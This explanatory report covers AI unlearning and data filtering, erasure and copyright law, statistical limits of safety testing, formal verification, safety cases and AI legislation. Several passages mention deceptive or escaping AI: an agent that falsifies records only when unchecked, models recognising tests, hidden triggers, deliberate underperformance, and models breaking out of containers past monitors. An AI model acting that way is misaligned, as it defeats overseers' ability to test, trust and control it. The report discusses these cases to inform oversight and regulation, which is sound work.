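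Filtering probably lasts longer than unlearning because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover. An attacker who retrains an unlearned model may only need to remove the disruption, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject. That takes more data and computing power but is still possible, so filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A filtered model connected to the internet may therefore be less safe than its test scores indicate. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, as in the high school chemistry example, and tests on small models provide little evidence about this.

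Official assessments rate filtering above unlearning, but Casper, who helped write two of them, is also one of O'Brien's co-authors. A replication on a larger model by a group with no connection to these authors would be useful.

Filtering is easiest to justify when the material itself is harmful, such as images of child abuse, because removing it does not prevent any legitimate use. It is harder to justify in computer security, where defenders and attackers study the same weaknesses. Filtering also cannot remove data from a model that has already been trained, so it does not help a person who asks for erasure afterward.

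### What data-protection law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, with exceptions that include some for the public interest and research. Computer scientists often assume that this right also covers any model trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that lawyers still dispute this.

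The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed part of the dispute in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model is not always anonymous just because it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to train it, or obtain them by asking it questions. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

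Under this test, a company could try to show that its model no longer reveals personal data after unlearning. But the evidence would have to cover more than the model's answers to ordinary questions. If the weights are public and a few hundred steps of retraining bring the data back, retraining is arguably a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A company that keeps its weights private has a stronger case.

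The opinion also covers models that companies developed with unlawfully processed data. Regulators can impose fines, restrict the processing or order a company to erase the data. If that is not enough, and the measure would be proportionate, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. The opinion mentions unlearning as one way a company might respond to complaints that a model repeats people's data, but it does not identify any technique as sufficient.

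In guidance published in 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, treats retraining as the way to honour a request about personal data in a model, but accepts that this will sometimes be disproportionate. A company may then rely on other measures, such as robust filters on the system's output, which suppress the data without removing it from the model.

Search engines provide a precedent for this. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when Google had to remove links about a person at their request, it had to do so on its European versions but not on every version worldwide. The information itself stayed online. If regulators treated chatbots in the same way, a filter might satisfy some requests. But it would not address a person's objection that the company never had permission to train on her data.

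Filters also create a privacy problem. To block a person's phone number, a company has to keep the number, or something derived from it, so that the filter can recognise it. Facebook had a similar problem when it tried to stop people from sharing intimate images without consent, because it asked victims to upload the images so that it could recognise copies.

Even retraining requires someone to find the data first, and companies do not usually organise training data by person. If a man asks for every photograph of himself to be deleted, the company has to decide whether that includes family pictures and pictures in which he walks past in the background, then find all the relevant pictures with imperfect software. Legal time limits make this harder. California's privacy law generally gives a business 45 days to respond, extendable once to 90, and training a large model can take months.

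### Deletion orders in the United States

American regulators have sometimes avoided the question of unlearning by ordering companies to delete their models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models developed with users' pictures. It reached similar settlements in 2022 over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Deletion is easier to check than unlearning because an inspector doesn't have to determine what information a model still contains.

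Deleting a whole model is also a blunt remedy. Those companies could lose their models and carry on with their main business, but deleting a leading language model because of one person's data would destroy something that millions of people use and that draws on data from millions of others. Bogen and colleagues call wholesale deletion in response to an individual erasure request an extreme reading of the GDPR. A regulator might reasonably reserve it for cases where unlawful data made up much of the training set or the company acted deliberately.

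### Copyright and the contents of a model

A copyright claim may concern the copies a developer made for training, the model itself or its output. Courts have reached different conclusions about the model itself. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics because they had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them. That month, the High Court in London held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stability's image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. Neither judgment settles whether unlearning would be an adequate remedy.

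If a model contains copies, a filter that only hides them may not be enough, because removing them matters apart from what the model outputs. Otherwise, rights holders will care mainly about outputs, and suppression becomes more useful.

Suppression also has limits for copyrighted material. A filter can block a long passage that matches a novel word for word, but it cannot reliably detect when a drawing is too similar to Spider-Man, because courts judge this case by case and American law permits some uses, such as parody. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing drawing would also block lawful ones.

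Unlearning is also weak evidence of whether a company copied an artist's work, as Bogen and colleagues explain. An accused company could train a model without her work and show that it still produces similar pictures, but other copies or imitations of her work may remain in the data. A difference between this model and the original would not prove copying either, because two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models.

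Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators accept reasonable best efforts where perfect results are impossible. This recommendation deserves some caution because many of them worked for Google, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from it. But their technical argument does not depend on the recommendation, and the recovery experiments support that argument. A legal standard that demanded perfect forgetting would leave companies with only retraining or deletion.

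### Matching the method to the purpose

Whether a method can serve a legal purpose depends mainly on whether the law requires removing data or preventing outputs, and on who controls the model.

| Purpose | What can serve it now | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a person's records out of a model | Retraining without them | Stop the model inferring the same facts from other data |
| Stopping a hosted chatbot from repeating someone's details | Output filters, perhaps with unlearning | Show that the details have left the weights |
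| Undoing the use of unlawfully collected data | Retraining or deleting the model | Spare the company the cost of a new model |
| Preventing copies of protected works in outputs | Filters that match long passages | Judge similarity, parody or fair use |
| Limiting dangerous knowledge in a hosted model | Unlearning, combined with filters and monitoring | Spare neighbouring subjects, such as virology |
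| Limiting dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model | Filtering the training data | Stop users from supplying the knowledge themselves |

An order to "remove" something from a model is therefore ambiguous, because a company could either retrain the model or quickly add a filter and claim to have complied. A regulator that wants the data removed should ask for records of a new training run. If it wants to stop the output, it should specify how often the safeguard may fail and against what kinds of attempts to get around it.

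Evidence that an open-weight model has forgotten dangerous knowledge should include an attempt to restore that knowledge. Casper and Mindermann list pre-release testing against deliberate retraining among their research priorities. The developer could report the model's score on dangerous questions before unlearning, after unlearning, and after an outside team has done a stated amount of hostile retraining. The report should also include scores on neighbouring subjects, so that hospitals and network engineers can see whether unlearning has made the model less useful to them.

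## Can anyone prove or bound how safely a frontier model will behave?

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) will behave safely, or put a reliable upper limit on how often it will fail in real use. Developers can bound a model's failure rate on requests like those in a test, and prove that some ordinary software works as specified, including parts of the system that confines a model. Safety claims about the model as a whole still depend on a written argument that people have to judge.

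### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a company draws 10,000 requests at random from real use, and its model handles all of them safely. The model may still fail on some fraction p of requests. If failures are independent, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians ask which p would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

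(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. For a model that answers 100 million requests a day, that limit still allows up to 30,000 daily failures. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once a day, the company would need 300 million tests without a failure.

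The 95% figure also depends on the company running the test only once. A model that fails on exactly 0.03% of requests has a 5% chance of a run with no failures. If the company repeats the test ten times with fresh requests and reports the best result, the chance of getting at least one such run rises to 40%. A regulator should therefore ask how many times the company ran the test.

Informal estimates of failure rates can sound stronger than they are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, so the test supports the claim with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million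 miles without an intervention.

### Why the bound does not carry over to real use

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 0.1% of real requests are of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on half of them. At 100 million requests a day, that makes 50,000 failures, well above the apparent limit of 30,000 from the tests. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice. A user can reframe a request several times, or change its context gradually, until the model gives an answer it would have refused to give at the start.

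Real use also changes after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Attackers are a bigger problem because they do not pick requests at random. If one request in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone searching for it may find it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

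The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and leading models increasingly recognise tests. The dishonest bookkeeping agent, which falsifies records only when it expects no one to check, would pass ten million tests as easily as ten. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, which testers would find practically impossible to detect unless they already knew it. More tests of the same kind don't solve either problem. A new model also needs new tests, since OpenAI acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

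### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For example, if a unit has weights 0.8 and −0.5 and both its inputs always lie between 0 and 1, its output is largest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, which gives 0.8. The output therefore never exceeds 0.8 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

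Adding layers makes the proof harder. Suppose two units both pass on the same number between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range can establish only that it lies between −1 and 1. Over dozens of layers, such ranges become too wide to be useful. A verifier can get an exact answer by treating the case where a unit passes on a number separately from the case where it passes on zero. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them without examining each one, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

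In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of 300-unit neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, which are still far smaller than leading language models. These tools usually prove something narrower, such as that tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph will not change its label.

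### Why "does not deceive" has no formal statement

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a precisely defined property to prove. The collision-avoidance networks take in five numbers, including distance and speed, so "directly ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of those numbers. A category of chatbot inputs such as "questions whose honest answer would embarrass the company" can't be defined by a range of input values.

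Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the world, so a proof that the chatbot follows this rule would need a detailed mathematical description of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract the model's beliefs reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues say similar problems arise for a rule that a model must never lie.

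A developer could replace the difficult property with one that is easier to measure, such as never contradicting an approved encyclopedia, but the chatbot could still deceive people by leaving things out. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that matches the real aim in normal conditions may stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. Even a rigorous proof would then guarantee the substitute property without guaranteeing the real aim.

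### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think that proofs could become the basis of AI safety. They call their family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI", and each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

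For a self-driving car, the specification could be a set of traffic and safety rules, ranked by importance. The world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather in particular scenarios. While the car drives, monitors would check whether those scenarios still apply. If they do not, the monitors would hand control to a backup system that meets a smaller set of rules.

They argue for the programme by analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attacks on a model are level 4. They think only levels 8 and above give strong guarantees.

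Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can support a safety guarantee even if the world is too complicated to model perfectly, as long as the model includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and somebody has to justify that rate.

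Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But that system's world model could be as unreadable as the rest of its weights, so its existence would not help inspectors. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead to list a range of things people might do and require the system to be safe in every case. But if the list includes everything people might do with a chemistry lesson, some of those uses will be harmful, and no chemistry lesson will meet the requirement.

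Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but writing assumptions down does not make them true.

Another objection is that proving even simple properties of software takes a great deal of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train AI systems to do this work, restricting them to mathematics and computer science so that they learn little about the outside world. Later progress supports the part of this proposal about writing proofs. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with machine-checkable proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. Jake Taylor,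 who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, adds that verification in engineering, biotechnology and defence lags behind. Faster proofs help less in those fields because the hard part there is stating what to prove.

Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. Bengio signed the 2024 paper supporting work on such guarantees, but the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, says these proofs are out of reach for large models today.

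### Proving the code, the container or the model

A mathematician can accept OpenAI's proofs without trusting the model that wrote them, because the proof checker is a separate program. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code written by people. Similarly, if a model translates a program from one language to another and supplies a proof that the two versions do the same thing, a user can check the proof without trusting the model.

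Proofs can also cover the systems around a model. Dalrymple and colleagues list several near-term targets: computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a limited time. These properties are comparatively easy to state. But attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not describe.

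A proof about a container does not show whether the model inside it is aligned. A perfectly confined model could still give a doctor false advice, because its answers have to leave the container to be of any use. A container can prevent an escape, though, even if the model is misaligned. A claim that a company has "verified" its AI system may refer to the code, the container or the model, but at present only the first two can realistically be verified.

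Most containment still depends on testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricted software environments inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out. If 300 independent attempts failed, the 3/n rule would put the chance of success below 1% per attempt, but only for attackers no better than those models, and the next model may be better.

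### How a safety case works

Developers who cannot prove that a whole system is safe can write a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and says the debate about using it for frontier AI is at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both building and releasing a model, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

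A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use, such as "training this model will not cause serious harm outside the company". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence. In this example, the smaller claims might be that the model is unlikely to try to break out, that the container would probably stop it if it tried, and that monitors would alert staff in time if it got through.

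In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that a model is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause the harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability is the simplest to support with tests, but developers can no longer argue it once models become capable enough. OpenAI could not have used it for the models that broke into Hugging Face. Developers must then argue from safeguards or trustworthiness, which means relying on monitors, alignment tests and interpretability tools that have known faults.

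Multiplying the probabilities from the smaller claims can understate the overall risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model has a 1% chance of trying to break out, the container fails 5% of the time, and monitors miss 10% of escapes. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 20,000. But that is too low if the monitors do worse against models that have already beaten the container, and a model skilled enough to beat one safeguard may well beat the next. If the monitors miss 80% of those escapes, the risk is one in 2,500.

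### What developers have written so far

Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for more capable models. It says a full case would need far more detailed measurements, could easily run to hundreds of pages, and should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering threats, evidence and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commends the reports' aim of candour but thinks the policy behind them depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

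On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines ask developers to:

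- clean training data of tasks that reward cheating, and set limits on test recognition that would block a run;
- attack their own containers with versions of the model still in training;
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- pause a run automatically if staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time.

Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still need a separate safety case for release. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review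 before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would be a great improvement.

### Where judgement decides

Parts of such a case can rest on firm evidence. An engineer might prove that access-control code is correct, and a monitor's miss rate on planted misbehaviour can be measured. Other steps rely on judgement. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It is sensible to look for problems in smaller runs, but there is no theory for how much good behaviour in a small run should reassure anyone about a larger one, so people at the company have to judge that themselves.

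Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally settle this through collective deliberation. Under OpenAI's proposal, managers at the company decide, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions. Those managers know the system better than any outsider, but they also want the run to finish. A veto gives a cautious manager power only if that manager is willing to use it against colleagues.

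A regulator who receives a safety case could ask the company to mark each claim as proved, measured or judged, and to name the person who made each judgement. Taylor similarly suggests that government suppliers state which constraints they have checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. A purchasing officer could then see, for example, that a supplier had proved its login system secure, measured its filter's miss rate on 10,000 requests, and judged that the model would not mislead its users.

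## Which laws and agreements depend on checks that do not yet exist?

Most AI laws passed by December 2026 require developers to publish plans, report incidents or follow procedures, and officials can confirm all of this without knowing what happens inside a model. Only a few phrases in the EU AI Act, the main test in a U.S. House bill titled the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and calls to halt AI development until someone shows that it is safe depend on checks that do not yet exist.

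### Publish, follow a procedure, or show a property

A law can require a developer to publish something, such as a plan for managing severe risks, or to follow a procedure, such as an annual audit. It can also require the model itself to have a property, such as a certain level of accuracy or an absence of deception.

Analysts can sort clauses by what would prove that a company had broken them. Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published its plan, and its records and staff will show whether it has skipped an audit. But to prove that a model lacks a required property, someone has to examine the model with a method that usually gives the right answer.

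A clause that requires a system to have some property is a problem only when nobody can measure that property. Many properties are easy to check. For example, a hospital can measure how often a system misreads X-rays by comparing its readings with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. Checking for a hidden aim is much harder. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

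| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Most demanding requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Output that users can interpret; "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Property |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Judge whether severe risks are acceptable, by criteria the company sets | Procedure |
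| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Procedure (earlier drafts: property) |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish, procedure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish safety information and report incidents | Publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Have an independent auditor check compliance each year | Procedure |
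| US FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee | Reduce catastrophic risk until the model's benefits outweigh it | Property |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | Procedure |

### What the EU AI Act asks companies to show

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for companies apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Annex IV lists the documents a provider must prepare for regulators. Mahale quotes two items from the text as amended in July 2026: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs.

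The wording allows two readings. On the modest one, a company can comply today by describing what it trained the system to do, on what data, and how staff should read the scores. On the strict one, it must explain how the model reaches its decisions, and the circuit evidence that Mahale tested is too unstable to support such an explanation. This ambiguity is common. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) finds that few regulations define what counts as a sufficient explanation, and that most do not specify how to evaluate one.

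Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that used a language model to refuse a loan could partly meet this requirement without looking inside the model, by running the application again with one fact changed. If the model approves the loan once a missed payment is removed, the missed payment affected the decision. This method can mislead when either of two facts would have been enough for a refusal, because removing only one doesn't change the result.

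Three other articles directly require systems to have certain properties. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the people using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Regulators could check the first two by testing people, for example by giving caseworkers a batch of files with errors planted in the system's output and counting how many they catch. Accuracy can also be measured. Robustness against attackers is harder to measure because nobody can list all the attacks in advance.

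A company that ran all these tests would still not know whether it had passed, because the Act leaves the passing scores to technical standards. For example, the Act does not specify whether oversight is effective if caseworkers catch 70% of the planted errors.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, avoids the problem in another way, by having companies that sign its safety chapter write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies assess each model against these criteria and report to the EU's AI Office. Officials can check that a company did this, but the criteria may be weak.

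### Did missing standards delay the EU's rules?

In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, and the bodies missed their 2025 deadline. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act's matching requirements. Without one, it has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and the regulator may disagree.

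In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, citing missing standards, late guidance and governments that had not yet appointed regulators. Many companies had also lobbied for lighter rules. The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines that would apply regardless. The amending regulation sets fixed dates instead. According to The National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

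Much of the missing work concerned ordinary matters such as record-keeping, risk management and quality control, which a committee can finish with more time. This delay is therefore not an admission that the duties are technically impossible. But more time will not produce a test for hidden aims if researchers do not have one.

### How American states stopped asking for proof

In 2024, California's legislators had to decide how much proof of safety to require from AI developers. As first introduced, SB 1047 exempted developers from its strictest duties if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. A later draft required "reasonable assurance". In August the legislators changed this to "reasonable care", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that version on 29 September.

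The change matters because assurance concerns the model itself, while care concerns how the developer behaved. A court would ask whether the company did what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. A company can take reasonable care with today's imperfect tests and still release a model that causes harm. Newsom objected for a different reason, arguing that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

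A year later he signed SB 53, which sets no safety level for models. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises it and the laws that followed. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois is the first state to add annual independent audits.

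These laws can work with existing methods, but a company can write a vague plan and follow it perfectly. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a company had run every deception test it promised, even if those tests cannot detect deception.

### Where the FRONTIER Act needs a missing check

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It contains all three kinds of demand. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and a report on each new model. An outside auditor would check each year whether they had "substantially complied" with the framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels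 of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability, and the comparison may be more lenient than it sounds. If a verifier simply multiplies probability by size, a model that will bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $1 billion. It would fail only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%.

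Under the bill, the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the government licenses the first one with room for clients, so no company has to hire a verifier that doesn't exist. But before licensing an applicant, an official must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. An official who took this literally might license nobody, and the duty would never begin. To start the scheme, the official would have to accept plans that cannot ensure that models reach that level.

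Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sees the open-endedness as a strength. The bill would fix one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate. To do that, the government would have to find out which verifiers are bad. Suppose a careless one approves five models a year that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. After five years, there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that no catastrophe has happened, in which case its record would look the same as a careful competitor's. Near misses would help the government identify careless verifiers, and so would the bill's requirement that verifiers list the limits on what they could assess.

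The burden of proof would often decide the outcome. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full one. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. If nobody could show whether the model was dangerous, the order would fail and the model would stay on sale. Under the first draft of SB 1047, the same uncertainty would have counted against the developer.

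Another bill would require something that inspectors can check. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. An inspector can test this by asking for a shutdown and timing it, though the test would not cover copies of a model that had already left the company's computers. The bill's definitions are a bigger weakness. They exclude incidents during structured testing from reporting and cover only systems that companies offer to others. These limits could exclude cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

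Neither bill was close to becoming law in early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte told a conference in September he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would keep stronger state laws in place and let officials order companies to fix inadequate safeguards, but she had not published the new text a week later. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Based on the election results Wiblin gives, overriding a veto would take about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted in favour.

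### The White House Accord and calls for a slower pace

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord doesn't depend on any missing method, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a safety committee that meets. But since the accord is voluntary, a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

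The understanding between the United States and China requires even less. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and to a continuing dialogue. Such a channel needs no inspectors, though a government may doubt what it is told about an incident.

Calls to slow AI development are harder to classify. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, the leaders of several American AI companies publicly agreed on 12 September 2026 that the industry needs to "pace" development so that oversight and security can keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Irreplaceable, a campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence,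 meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

Inspectors could check a halt to AI development by confirming that large training runs had stopped, but deciding when to end the halt would be harder. A widely signed 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Nobody can currently supply the evidence such a consensus would need. Supporters may see this as a reason for the ban, but the ban would probably last until researchers find new methods, however long that takes.

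A permanent ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it, but someone still has to recognise superintelligence. Testers would need to measure a model's abilities reliably, and a model may underperform on purpose. Drafters would probably ban something easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size.

### Why inspectors can count chips but not read aims

Training a leading model requires a great deal of specialised equipment, which an inspector can count. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, which is more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes. Few companies make such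 chips, and a building that uses this much power is hard to hide.

Inspecting a data centre's chips and electricity use does not reveal a model's aims. Two data centres could use the same chips and amount of electricity to train an honest model and a deceptive one. The two models' weights files could be the same size, and an inspector who had both files would have no reliable way to tell which model was deceptive.

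Older arms treaties show the same contrast. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material by weight, and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 depends on purpose, because it permits dangerous germs for peaceful uses such as vaccine research, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. Purpose can still work as a legal test. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses it, but adds declarations, inspections and lists of chemicals.

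Treaty proposals for AI have mostly followed the nuclear model. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, calls for governments to adopt suitable measures on transparency and oversight but lets them choose the measures.

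Limits on computing power have weaknesses too. Lower limits are harder to police. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 1,000 chips for a month and 1.4 megawatts, which could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with little computing power could fall outside the law. Copying a finished model also takes hardly any computing power. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which limits on training would not detect.

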